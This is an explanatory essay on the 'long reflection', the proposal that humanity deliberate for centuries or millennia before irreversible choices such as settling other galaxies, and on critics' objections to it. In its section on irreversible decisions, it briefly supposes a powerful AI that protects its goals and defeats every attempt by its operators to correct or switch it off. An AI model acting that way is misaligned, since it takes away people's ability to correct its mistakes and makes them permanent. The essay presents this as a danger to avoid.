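# How long humanity should deliberate before irreversible choices

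## What the long reflection is and how long people have said it should last

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from extinction, works out what is valuable before it makes irreversible decisions. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, described it by that name in two interviews in 2018. The philosopher Toby Ord then developed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

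Suppose that people learn to build probes that copy themselves and can settle other galaxies. Whoever launches the first ones will decide, for millions of years, whether a large part of the universe fills with people, with machines, or with minds that only feel bliss, or stays empty. Should people launch the probes this year, or think for a century or ten thousand years first?

Ord makes the long reflection the second of three steps in a plan for humanity. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It then reflects on its potential, and only after that starts to realise it, guided by whatever understanding the reflection has produced.

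The order matters because waiting can be dangerous. Each year of delay carries a background risk, the chance of disaster in that year. This has to be weighed against the decision risk, the chance that the irreversible decision would go badly wrong if taken now. Existential security brings the background risk close to zero, so people can work on the decision risk without hurry. It gives them "room to breathe", a phrase of Ord's that the essay *For A Deep Reflection* quotes at the start. By waiting, they gain option value, the value of keeping a choice open until they know more.

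In passages that Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA (2020), gathered in *Quotes about the long reflection*, Ord compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries in many fields while ordinary life carried on. He thinks humanity needs enough confidence in "the broad shape of what we are aiming at" before each bold step that might be irreversible, but he does not ask it to reach a final answer before doing anything.

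In the interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, MacAskill described a civilisation with almost no extinction risk left and far greater intelligence and technology than today's. Perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what has value. Meanwhile, they would hold off on settling the stars or building civilisation in any one direction. He hoped people with very different values could all support this, since none would have to concede the argument in advance.

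He defended the number by comparing humanity to a person choosing a career. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that someone should think for at least a few minutes before committing to one path, or for at least 0.1 per cent of the career's length. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its life as 48 minutes is of an 80,000-hour career, and Wiblin's 0.1 per cent would be a million years. Both figures depend only on the length of the future, not on how hard the moral questions are or how fast people make progress on them.

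### The proposed lengths

Only a few people have given a length for the reflection. Besides MacAskill and Ord, they include Hilary Greaves and colleagues, who gave one in the 2019 research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy on the forum LessWrong. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* lists four of their figures. The economist Robin Hanson quoted the same list to attack the whole idea (Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*). Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, later reported a much smaller figure from unpublished discussions.

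A figure such as 10,000 years can mean that humanity should be willing to deliberate for that long if that is what it takes to become nearly sure of the right answer. It can also be a forecast that the work will take 10,000 years, even with a serious and coordinated effort. Someone can accept the first claim and still expect the work to be finished within a decade.

| Who and when | Length | Kind of claim |
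|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, January 2018 | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands | Worth |
| MacAskill, September 2018 | Perhaps a million years | Worth |
| Greaves and colleagues, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | Part of a definition |
| Dai, 2019 | Thousands or millions of years | Unclear from the phrase alone |
| Ord, 2020 | Centuries or more | Worth |
| MichaelA, 2020 | Under 10,000 years | Both worth and forecast |
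| Aldred, 2024, reporting others | Possibly weeks | Forecast |

MacAskill's figures for the length of the long reflection are not estimates of how long ethics will take, since they grew a hundredfold within a year with no new evidence about the difficulty of ethics. He called 10,000 years "absolutely nothing" beside the billions that humanity might last. Eight months later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), he said much the same of a million years. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill*, he spoke of "perhaps" tens of thousands of years. His advice has stayed constant. He told the Future of Life Institute that we should get into a position where people can take as long as they need, though he also said he thought so orderly a process very unlikely.

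Ord says it is unclear how long the long reflection would need to be, but guesses that it would be "worth spending centuries (or more)" before making major irreversible changes. He thinks humanity could deliberate even longer about plans such as settling other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach.

Greaves and colleagues commit to less than their place in the list suggests. They give the figure of tens of thousands of years while describing the idea, qualify it with "perhaps", and then ask whether humanity is in a situation that would warrant such a period at all. They also cite a 2018 draft by Greg Lewis titled *The not-so-Long Reflection?*, so doubts about the length are about as old as the term. Aird suspected that humanity "should, or at least will" spend less than 10,000 years, which is both a recommendation and a prediction. Dai's phrase, as the EA Forum Wiki quotes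 it, could be read as either.

The figure of weeks has the least support. Aldred gives it in a footnote, as a possibility that some people take seriously because AI systems could do most of the thinking, and the discussions behind it are private. It is more than ten million times shorter than the million years but does not contradict it, because MacAskill was saying how much time humanity could spare, while the people Aldred reports were guessing how much it would need.

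### Which decisions cannot be undone

In this debate, an irreversible decision is one that nobody can undo later, or that people could undo only through sacrifices nobody would accept. Writers on the long reflection usually have four such decisions in mind: settling space, fixing the values of powerful AI, setting up a permanent world government, and altering human nature.

Settling space comes closest to being strictly irreversible, because of physical limits. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a probe leaves at close to that speed, no later probe can make up its head start. The universe is also expanding, and galaxies that a ship could reach today will eventually be beyond the reach of any ship or signal from Earth. If a group sends settlers there now, anyone who later regrets the decision may never be able to reach them. This is the standard example for MacAskill and for Greaves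 and colleagues.

Whether a mistake in a powerful AI's values can be undone depends largely on how people build it. If its operators can still correct it or switch it off, the mistake may do only temporary damage. If the system protects its goals and is strong enough to defeat every attempt to change them, the mistake is effectively permanent. In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill gave the example of a society that has obedient AI systems running its economy and simply tells them to find out what is right and do it. He called that reckless, even though he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral facts to find. It would be a handover, which means giving AI systems the authority to decide rather than only advise. In deference, by contrast, a person keeps the authority but adopts an adviser's judgement because the adviser gave it, without being persuaded by the reasons.

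A world government is in principle reversible, since people have repealed constitutions and brought down empires. The worry is that one could have the means to prevent its own removal indefinitely. That would produce lock-in, a state in which one set of values or rulers stays in place for a very long time. Ord's guiding principle for the reflection is to minimize lock-in. But he notes that causing human extinction would close off every other option, so a society that wants to keep its choices open has a reason to rule out that one. He suggests doing so with delays or large supermajorities, like those that protect constitutions, which would make the rule deliberately hard but not impossible to reverse.

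Changes to human nature are the hardest case. Surgeons or geneticists might one day be able to undo an alteration to the brain, but the alteration itself might leave people unwilling to reverse it. Advocates and critics classify these changes differently. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, MacAskill said that higher intelligence and greater empathy look like improvements on almost any moral view, and so should be welcomed along the way. The EA Forum Wiki's summary of the critics' case counts cognitive enhancement among the large irreversible decisions that the reflection is supposed to consider before humanity makes them. The critics add that humanity may have to make several of those decisions just to reach existential security.

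How long people should deliberate over a decision depends partly on how reversible it is. If a choice is only hard to reverse, people can roughly estimate the harm of a mistake and compare it with the harm of delay. If it is strictly irreversible, they can't correct a mistake later, so they have to rely on the thinking done beforehand. Ord's test applies to each bold step separately, so a constitutional reform could come centuries before a launch to another galaxy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher whom Aldred quotes, goes further and doubts that the reflection needs to be a distinct phase. He thinks it might continue into the deep future and take up new questions, some of them local, as they arise. On that view, there is no single answer to how long the reflection should last, though there is still an answer to how long it should last before a particular step.

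### Calendar time and the amount of reasoning

Calendar time is the number of years that pass during deliberation. The amount of reasoning done in those years is another quantity, and a crude formula connects them:

amount of reasoning = number of thinkers × speed of thought × calendar time

MacAskill's 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years would do 100 trillion person-years of reasoning. A hundred billion AI systems, each thinking a thousand times as fast as a person and equally well, would do the same amount in one year. Aldred reports the view that, for this reason, calendar time is probably a poor measure of a reflection in which fast AI systems do most of the reasoning. The newer term "deep reflection" was introduced for the same reason. It refers to a process with the same aim as the long reflection, but measured by depth instead of years.

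The formula treats all person-years as interchangeable, but they are not, because much of philosophy happens in sequence. Someone makes an argument, someone else finds the flaw, and a third person repairs the argument or gives it up. Adding thinkers lets more of these exchanges run in parallel, but it does little to shorten any one of them. A year of debate among 10,000 times as many people contains as many person-years as 10,000 years of human debate, but only one year of consecutive replies. Faster thinking does shorten the exchanges, at least for those who think faster.

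MacAskill wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy and supply arguments, while people kept the judgement about right and wrong or handed it over only gradually. Under that arrangement, human speed would limit how quickly the reflection could finish. AI systems could produce a thousand years' worth of argument in an afternoon, but people would still need time to read it, argue about it and change their minds.

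The costs and benefits of waiting also depend on different things. Background risk and deaths among people alive today accumulate with time, while decision risk falls, if at all, with the amount and quality of the reasoning. For example, in an interview that a commenter quotes under MichaelA's collection, Ord's standard for success is a consensus of the kind that people in a thousand years would still agree with. Humanity could aim for such a consensus without waiting a thousand years, but without waiting it would be hard to know whether it had succeeded.

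## The argument that the stakes justify waiting for millennia

The case for a very long wait compares two losses. A moral mistake built into the settlement of other galaxies could ruin most of what humanity might ever achieve, while a few thousand years of delay would cost almost none of it. Pieced together from what MacAskill and Ord have said and written, the argument runs as follows:

1. Earlier societies were confident and badly wrong about morality, so people today probably are too.
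2. Some of the decisions ahead, such as how to settle space, would make today's errors permanent.
3. Reflection makes such errors less likely.
4. The people who finish reflecting will be able and willing to act on what they have learned.
5. On a cosmic scale, the delay costs almost nothing.

Therefore humanity should reflect before it takes those decisions, for thousands of years if need be.

### Why people today are probably wrong about something important

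In an interview passage that MichaelA collected, MacAskill uses Aristotle as an example of moral error. He describes Aristotle as incredibly smart, morally committed and far ahead of his time on many issues. Yet Aristotle defended slavery on the ground that some people could not have good things in life without it. MacAskill reasons that if a man who devoted his life to moral questions could be that wrong, people today have probably made mistakes that their descendants will find just as appalling.

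*For A Deep Reflection* applies the same idea to space. Settlers who left a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery across the galaxy, those who left sixty years ago would have taken segregation, and those who left now might take factory farming. The last example is weaker evidence because many people do not yet accept that factory farming is a serious wrong, but the historical pattern doesn't depend on it. Past societies also thought they had avoided major moral error, so today's confidence is poor evidence that people now have.

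Subtler errors than slavery can also be harmful. The same essay compares two theories of how to value a population. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. Critical-level views count only the welfare above some threshold, and subtract any shortfall below it. Suppose the threshold is 2 and a civilisation creates a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. Totalists would count that as a gain of a trillion, and critical-level theorists as a loss of a trillion. Both theories have serious defenders, and a well-meaning civilisation could do enormous harm by acting on the wrong one.

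The example of Aristotle fits the rest of the argument poorly, though, because he reflected for decades, with great ability, and still defended slavery. Defenders of a long reflection can answer that he was one man in one slave-owning society, whereas a long reflection would have billions of people criticising each other's views. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that the number and variety of critics matter at least as much as the length of the reflection.

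### What a delay of 10,000 years would cost

If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is 0.001 per cent of its future. How much humanity would lose by waiting that long depends on what happens in the meantime. It could lose the energy that stars release while nobody uses it, and access to distant galaxies as they drift out of reach.

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by leaving stars unused. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds about 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in using them forgoes more than 10 trillion lives. The number is far larger if simulated minds count. A computer powered by one star might run 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10^17, so each star could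 power 10^25 minds. Across the supercluster, that comes to 10^38 lives a century, or roughly 10^29 a second.

Figures like these seem to be a reason to hurry, but Bostrom drew the opposite lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay that people could realistically cause would use up only a tiny part of the time available, whereas a catastrophe would forfeit all of it. He concluded that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The sum behind this is short:

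longest delay worth accepting = reduction in risk × length of the future

If humanity's future would last a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 10 million years. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, so a locked-in moral error can count. By the same calculation, waiting 10,000 years is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an error by more than one in 100,000.

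The loss of distant galaxies is smaller still. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how much of the universe a signal sent from Earth today could ever reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, the signal could reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, of which there are about 20 billion. That radius shrinks by about one light year each year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach, a yearly loss of one part in 5 billion. A wait of 10,000 years would put about 30,000 galaxies out of reach, or 0.0002 per cent of those reachable today.

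| Length of wait | Reachable galaxies lost | Share of a billion-year future used up |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.001% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 1% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 10% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | All of it |

Ord gives the galaxy figures for a million years and upwards, and the other entries are calculated by proportion. Even if both losses count in full, waiting 10,000 years reduces the future's value by about 0.0012 per cent.

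*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) holds that the relative loss from waiting is the one that matters, because the benefits of waiting apply on the same scale. A loss of 30,000 galaxies is large in absolute terms, but improving what humanity does with 20 billion galaxies by one part in 100,000 is worth as much as 200,000 galaxies.

Some of the assumptions behind these figures are uncertain. Ord relies on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Current measurements fit that model, but if it is wrong, the limits could be very different. The loss from unused starlight may also be overstated. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can turn 5.7 per cent of its mass into light. For a civilisation able to exploit that, the starlight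 wasted during deliberation would be a small share of the energy available.

Humanity could lose more by waiting if there are other civilisations, since, as Bostrom notes, they might settle parts of the universe before humans arrive. But a delay of 10,000 years would matter little against a distant rival. If both sides expanded at close to the speed of light, and space itself were not expanding, the delay would move their meeting point by about 5,000 light years, a small fraction of the width of the Milky Way. The loss would be large only if the rival were already nearby, or on Earth.

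The loss from waiting also seems small only if we value a benefit equally whenever it comes, as utilitarians usually do. Someone who discounts the future by just 0.1 per cent a year would value a benefit 10,000 years away at about 1/22,000 of the same benefit today, and so would see the wait as ruinous. The calculation also leaves out the people alive today, who would die before the reflection ended.

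During a long delay, background extinction risk matters much more than the loss of galaxies. A yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about 1 per cent over 10,000 years, some 800 times the share of galaxies lost in that time. The claim that waiting loses almost nothing is therefore true only after humanity has reached existential security.

### Why a cheap delay need not be a long one

Even when delay does little harm, another year of reflection is worthwhile only if it improves the eventual decision by enough to outweigh that harm. Ord applies this test to launching spacecraft and concludes that a year's delay is justified if it improves their speed, the chance of success or the quality of what follows by one part in 5 billion.

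A made-up example shows what the test implies for moral reflection. Suppose the chance of a ruinous moral error starts at 50 per cent and halves with every century of reflection, there is no background risk, and each year of delay loses one billionth of the future's value. Then people should stop after about 2,200 years, because another year would lower the chance of error by less than one in a billion. They should stop after about 250 years if the chance halves every decade, and after about 18,000 if it halves every thousand years.

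Higher stakes add surprisingly little to how long people should wait. If the future were a thousand times longer, each year of delay would use up a thousandth as large a share of it, but in the example with centuries people should wait only about a thousand years more. In MacAskill's comparison with choosing a career, the time for reflection grows in proportion to the length of the future, so the wait would be a thousand times longer. The right wait depends much more on how fast reflection removes error, which nobody has measured, than on the size of the future.

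Reflection could add errors. A reader who commented on *For A Deep Reflection* argued that each step of reasoning may contain a mistake, so a long chain of thought that nobody checks against the world will probably go wrong somewhere. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, a chain of 100 steps has a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. The reader would rather reflect while expanding, and learn by trying things. Critics can catch some mistakes without experiments, as they do in mathematics, but moral philosophers have no test as widely accepted as mathematicians' standard for a valid proof.

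The essay responds to general scepticism about reflection. It argues that anyone who doubts that more reflection would help should probably want people to reflect less than they do now, since today's amount is unlikely to be exactly right. This is a fair reason to expect some gain from extra thought, but not to expect the gains to continue for thousands of years.

### Whether reflection finds better values or only different ones

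MacAskill hopes that reflection would lead people to the same answer. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that if there is a correct moral view, very well-informed people with vast amounts of time should converge on it. If they didn't, he would become more doubtful that there is one. But agreement would not prove that they had found it, because people with the same schooling, or exposed to the same propaganda, might agree and still be wrong.

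Suppose instead that there is no moral truth independent of what people value. Many philosophers then say that people should value whatever they would value under better conditions, such as having all the facts and unlimited time to think. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this view idealizing subjectivism in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). It had been close to his best guess, but he came to doubt that it could supply the authoritative standard people hope for. A long reflection is roughly an attempt to create those better conditions for everyone, so his doubts apply to it too.

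His main difficulty is deciding which conditions count as better. A novel might regularly turn its readers into egoists even though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. If an altruist learns that it would convert her too, should an ideal reflection include reading it? She now regards it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. Without moral truth, one cannot ask which version of her is closer to the truth.

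Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light moving among tiny mirrors, for reasons the present Joe lacks the concepts to understand. Galaxy Joe insists that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He may have seen something precious, or he may have changed so much that the present Joe has no reason to follow his wishes.

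Cases like these suggest that the result of reflection could depend on the path it takes. Suppose two identical civilisations each reflect for 10,000 years, and only one comes across the novel in its first century. One might end up with a refined egoism and the other with a refined altruism, and each would endorse its own conclusions. Another 10,000 years might only increase their disagreement. Ord raises a related worry that the values of civilisations lasting billions of years may drift until their original aims fail, and it is unclear whether that would generally be for the better.

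People's present values may not identify the right path, because they may contain the errors that reflection should remove. Appealing to their idealised values is circular, because those values depend on which idealisation they go through. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot forever try to copy the selves they would become. At some point they have to choose what to value, and waiting longer would not remove the need to choose.

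Lukas Gloor has written a series of posts against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks. In *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* (2022), he argues that people cannot consistently be uncertain about morality and confident that moral realism is true. He suggests that people who call themselves morally uncertain may be unsure what they would value after ideal reflection, may be unsure whether moral realism is true, or may simply have under-defined values. People with under-defined values have no settled answer to find. Reflection would partly create their answer, and it may not need any particular length of time.

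Realists can reply that path dependence is a practical problem. If there is a moral truth, some ways of reflecting lead towards it and others lead away. But while people can check a clock against a more accurate one, they have no independent measure of moral truth with which to test a way of reflecting. Even if there is a truth for a long reflection to find, realists could not be sure that the reflection was heading towards it.

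Reflection can help even if there is no moral truth. *For A Deep Reflection* compares morality with beauty, arguing that someone who thinks beauty is subjective would still plan carefully before trying to make the universe as beautiful as possible. Gloor also denies, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* and elsewhere, that rejecting moral realism means that nothing matters. Carlsmith gives examples of mistakes people can make by their own standards. A man cares for what he thinks is a puppy, but it is a robot without feelings. A woman prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, so she keeps paying to swap her holiday tickets. Both would change their minds once they knew the facts or noticed the inconsistency.

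Aristotle's mistake was partly of this kind. As MacAskill describes it, the defence of slavery rested on a factual claim, that some people could have good lives only if others were enslaved. People can show that this claim is false without settling whether moral truths exist. This reply supports the premise that reflection reduces error, but it weakens the case for waiting millennia. Correcting false beliefs and inconsistent preferences may take a long time, but there is no obvious reason it should take 10,000 years.

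If people never agree, they may have to compromise. MacAskill suggested that different parts of a future civilisation could pursue different values. He also considered giving each of 10 billion people an equal share of the universe and letting them trade. He guessed that each share would be a thousand galaxies, but Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies would make it two. He worried that if there is a correct answer about which values to pursue, many owners might miss it. Someone who doubts that there is one has less reason to delay the division, although an unfair division could be permanent.

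### Whether careful people would be in charge

Keeping a choice open is valuable only if someone will later make good use of it. The argument for a long reflection therefore depends on the people who learn more staying in control and caring about what they have learned.

Gloor challenged this assumption in an earlier article, *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, which MichaelA quotes at length. It concerns people whose values prioritize preventing bad outcomes. Others had told them to work on preventing extinction anyway, because wiser descendants could always decide not to settle space if settling it would be bad. Gloor answered that if careful altruists who are willing to change course control the future, most of the bad outcomes will already have been averted. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and compassionate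 people lose control. In those cases, the option not to settle space is worthless because nobody who would use it well still has it.

Oswald-Drummond makes the same objection in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, arguing that the inhabitants of a terrible future are unlikely to be able or willing to reflect together and end it. The post also quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who point out that people good enough to give up settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly well. Waiting for their judgement therefore gains less than it seems.

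An example with invented numbers shows how strong the objection could be. Suppose careful and careless people are equally likely to end up in charge. Without reflection, the careful people would make a mistake that loses 10 units of value, and reflection would prevent it. The careless people would not reflect, and they would cause a disaster that destroys 1,000 units. The expected loss is 505 units, and reflection removes 5 of them, about 1 per cent. Raising the chance that careful people take charge by one percentage point would remove 9.9 units, nearly twice as much.

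The objection weakens the argument about extinction more than it weakens the case for the long reflection. Oswald-Drummond's post targets the claim that preventing extinction keeps options open, but, as one commenter complained, its title makes it easy to misread as an attack on keeping options open in general. Ord and MacAskill require more than survival before the reflection starts. Its benefits therefore depend on humanity getting that far, and nobody can count them in full when deciding what to do today.

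A civilisation may choose badly even after long reflection. Another commenter warned that many people hold values that could make a human-controlled future terrible, such as a belief in harsh retribution or a willingness to accept enormous suffering for enormous benefits. Thinking longer might soften such values, or it might only make people better at defending them.

In MichaelA's excerpt, Gloor also gives reasons to think that some option value survives. Some risk of bad outcomes would remain after a long reflection, so careful people would still have something to prevent. They would also know more, and discoveries in fields such as infinite ethics, which deals with infinite amounts of value, could change which dangers look worst. If reflection led many people to care most about creating good things, the future would probably contain more of those things than now seems likely. Gloor thinks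 these reasons raise the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", though not overwhelmingly.

In a passage reproduced in Oswald-Drummond's post, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that if people settle space before they have reflected together, the vast distances between their settlements could make it much harder for them to cooperate later in preventing suffering. This gives people who are most worried about the worst futures a reason to delay settling space, even if they don't trust their descendants to decide well.

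## Whether a society could hold off irreversible change for centuries

Even if humanity would lose almost nothing by a long delay, someone would have to restrain the people who don't want to wait. Critics of the long reflection doubt that anyone could do this for centuries without an oppressive government. They add that such a government could itself become permanent.

### How ordinary choices become irreversible

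Hanson's 2021 argument against the idea starts from the claim that people's many small choices are correlated, because people share desires and plan around what they expect others to do. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to changes so broad and deep that people could reverse them only at enormous cost. For example, drivers, builders and town councils rebuilt the world's cities around the car through millions of separate choices, and undoing this now would mean rebuilding most suburbs.

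Preventing all irreversible change would take much more control than preventing catastrophes. Governments need to watch only a limited number of dangers to stop nuclear wars, asteroid strikes and pandemics, but to prevent all such change they would have to supervise the everyday choices that produce it, everywhere and for centuries. Hanson thinks coordination on this scale "really would deserve the name 'world government'".

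He also doubts that such a regime would end. People who grew up in a static society devoted to debating values might come to see it as proper and even ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision. With a threshold of 95 per cent, any group larger than 5 per cent could keep the reflection going forever, causing the lock-in that the rule was meant to prevent.

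A society could guard against this by agreeing beforehand on how the reflection ends. It might set a date, or stop once new arguments no longer change people's minds. It could also agree in advance how to divide resources if people still disagree at the end. But nobody knows the right date, and people who liked their share under the agreed division would have a reason to refuse every compromise until the reflection ended.

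The usual reply to Hanson is that nobody proposed what he attacks. In Ord's account, ordinary life and progress continue during the reflection, and people postpone only major commitments. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few limited areas for a limited time. Cities and customs could keep changing as they do now if the delay covered only a short list of named decisions, such as launching probes to other galaxies.

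How well this reply works depends on what is on the list. Ord's examples of bold steps include genetically improving human biology and leaving people free to adopt many new biological forms. Those changes would come from the separate choices of millions of patients and parents, so Hanson's objection applies to them fully. A reader who discussed his essay on the EA Forum argued that if scientists learned to stop ageing, no government could realistically fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding, for a thousand years, any treatment that let people live past 120. The reader thought people could delay technologies that are very expensive and bring no clear personal benefit. Probes that take millions of years to arrive fit that description well, but powerful AI does not, because it makes money immediately.

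Another reader suggested that humanity could accept changes that are very hard to reverse and refuse only those that are irreversible in principle. Someone objected that perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible if people will commit unlimited resources to reversing it, but no amount of resources would let people recall settlers from a galaxy that has moved out of reach. Whether a society could prevent irreversible changes depends heavily on how it defines them. Hanson counts a change as irreversible if reversing it would take enormous resources, and on that definition there are far too many irreversible changes to prevent.

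Other defenders concede that a long reflection might be rather dystopian but think the alternatives are worse, such as AI that destroys humanity or a society of brain emulations (software copies of human brains) whose values drift under economic pressure. Hanson, who wrote a book about such a society, *The Age of Em*, answered that it would contain a great deal he values, probably more than today's world does. Another reader pointed out that the reflection is supposed to begin after humanity has dealt with dangers like these, so averting them can't be counted among its benefits. The fairer comparison is with what an already secure civilisation would do if it didn't stop to reflect.

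### Whether humanity can become safe without deciding too much

The plan requires humanity to achieve existential security before it begins the reflection. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that this order is circular, because humanity may be unable to make itself safe without first making the decisions that the reflection is supposed to settle.

Stocker's main example is nuclear war. He thinks removing the risk would take radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or a single dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to create such an order is the kind of question a long reflection should consider. He makes the same point about human enhancement. MacAskill imagines that the people who reflect may have augmented their intelligence, but if augmentation is a mistake, they will have made it before they start reflecting. Stocker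 accepts that a later society might repair some earlier errors, such as environmental damage, but doubts it could undo changes to human nature or certain political reforms.

In *The Precipice*, Ord expects security to require less than this. He guesses that humanity could best achieve it with only the binding international rules needed to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone. He warns that a world government with a single point of control could increase existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or locking in bad values. Accepting a treaty that provides for inspections would leave most of the large questions open, because states could later withdraw from it.

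The rules would still have to be strong, because keeping the total risk of extinction below 0.1 per cent over 10,000 years would require a yearly risk under about one in ten million. A treaty that any government could leave at will seems unlikely to achieve that. If humanity has to be safer before it starts to reflect, it must also settle more of its political future beforehand.

The circularity is therefore only partial. Humanity has to make some decisions early, but it can try to make them in ways that later generations could reverse. Other decisions, such as whether to settle distant galaxies, can wait because they matter little to surviving the next few centuries. Stocker's objection rules out reaching safety with every important question still open, but there is still a case for postponing decisions that safety does not require.

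### Whether 500 generations would keep to the agreement

Even if humanity reaches security, Stocker doubts that it could then wait for 10,000 years. That is about 500 generations, and the earliest would be making sacrifices for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Philosophers might enjoy the period, but many others would have to give up gains from new technologies that they would never see. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether people alive today should serve as pillars "supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". Much longer lives would help, because the people who waited could see the results, but humanity would also have to decide during the reflection whether to extend lives that far.

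The incentive to cheat may be harder to deal with than boredom or resentment. A group that values reaching the stars first more than a wiser decision by everyone together has a selfish reason to leave early. Once others suspect this, they expect the reflection to fail, so they have less reason to wait. Stocker concludes that if everyone knew it was selfishly rational to break the agreement, they would also know that the reflection had no chance of finishing. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this, and creating them would again mean deciding first and reflecting later.

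His conclusion is too strong. A group gains by leaving early only if it is likely to succeed and would get more than its promised share at the end. Inspectors who can detect launch preparations reduce the group's chance of success, and a guaranteed share gives the group something to lose. But the agreement would have to be extraordinarily reliable. The table shows its chance of surviving if the yearly chance that someone breaks it stays constant.

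| Yearly chance of a break | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agreement that would probably last a century could be almost certain to fail within ten thousand years. A single breach might make space settlement irreversible, because nobody could overtake the first probes. By contrast, if one country altered its citizens' genes too early, the rest of the world could still decline to follow. Because an agreement is more likely to fail the longer it has to last, there is a practical reason to prefer reflecting for decades or centuries, even for someone who accepts that the stakes would justify much longer.

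Stocker thinks the best answer to his own objection is that the reflection might be very short. He cites an estimate that all the humans who have ever lived performed about 10^36 mental operations. A computer the size of a planet could perform 10^42 a second, and so repeat all that thinking in a millionth of a second. If computation can answer moral questions, a reflection might take days, and few people would have time to cheat. He replies that someone would still have to build the machine, and humanity could take a disastrous path in the meantime.

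He also questions whether thinking in isolation would work. The historian Thucydides wanted to write a work for all time, but could not have written it without living through a particular war. If great works owe their strengths as well as their faults to the circumstances in which people write them, a quiet period set aside for philosophy might produce worse philosophy.

### Whether beliefs improve without competition

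In 2022 Larks, a writer on the EA Forum, gave a general argument for that doubt. People with false beliefs do worse under competition. A tribe that misunderstands its prey goes hungry, an army that misjudges its enemy loses, and a firm that misjudges its customers goes bankrupt. If the long reflection removed war, economic growth and expansion into space, it would also remove much of this feedback. More ideas would then spread because they are fun to believe, because they show loyalty or because doubters are punished, and fewer would spread because they are true.

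Larks's historical example is Japan, whose rulers closed the country to most foreign contact from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth. He says that, to his knowledge, Japan did not use this seclusion to produce any great advance. This is thin evidence, because it is a single case and Japan's rulers were trying to keep control, not to give people time to think about ethics. The case does suggest that keeping out foreign pressure for two centuries is not enough to produce intellectual progress.

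Larks also thinks that a halt to growth would damage debate directly. Most people can become better off together when an economy grows, but without growth one person's gain is more often another's loss, so people put more effort into political struggles over what already exists. Moral arguments are useful in those struggles, but the people making them have decided in advance that they deserve more.

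MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* proposes free movement between societies as a partial substitute for competition, because people's choices of where to live give some evidence about which societies are better. Larks replies that a society might be pleasant because it lives off others, for instance by attracting adults whom other societies have raised. MacAskill also wants to prevent any one country from becoming powerful enough to dominate the rest, possibly by limiting its population. A popular country that reached the limit would have to turn migrants away, and their choices would no longer give evidence about which societies are better.

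Lukas Gloor raised a different worry in a comment. Many committed altruists form their values in response to urgent problems, so people might develop different moral identities in a world that has solved those problems or put them on hold. He does not claim that these identities would be worse.

Larks acknowledges that most of his argument depends on a severe reading of the proposal, with little or no growth. He chose to attack that version because he thinks future generations might adopt it. If commerce, science and ordinary life continue, as Ord expects, bridges will still fall down when engineers make mistakes, and firms will still lose money. Only the ban on settling other stars would restrict growth, and not for a long time. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much. If energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, it would take about 3,000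 years to reach the Sun's entire output. Steady growth could therefore continue through a few centuries of reflection, but probably not through 10,000 years.

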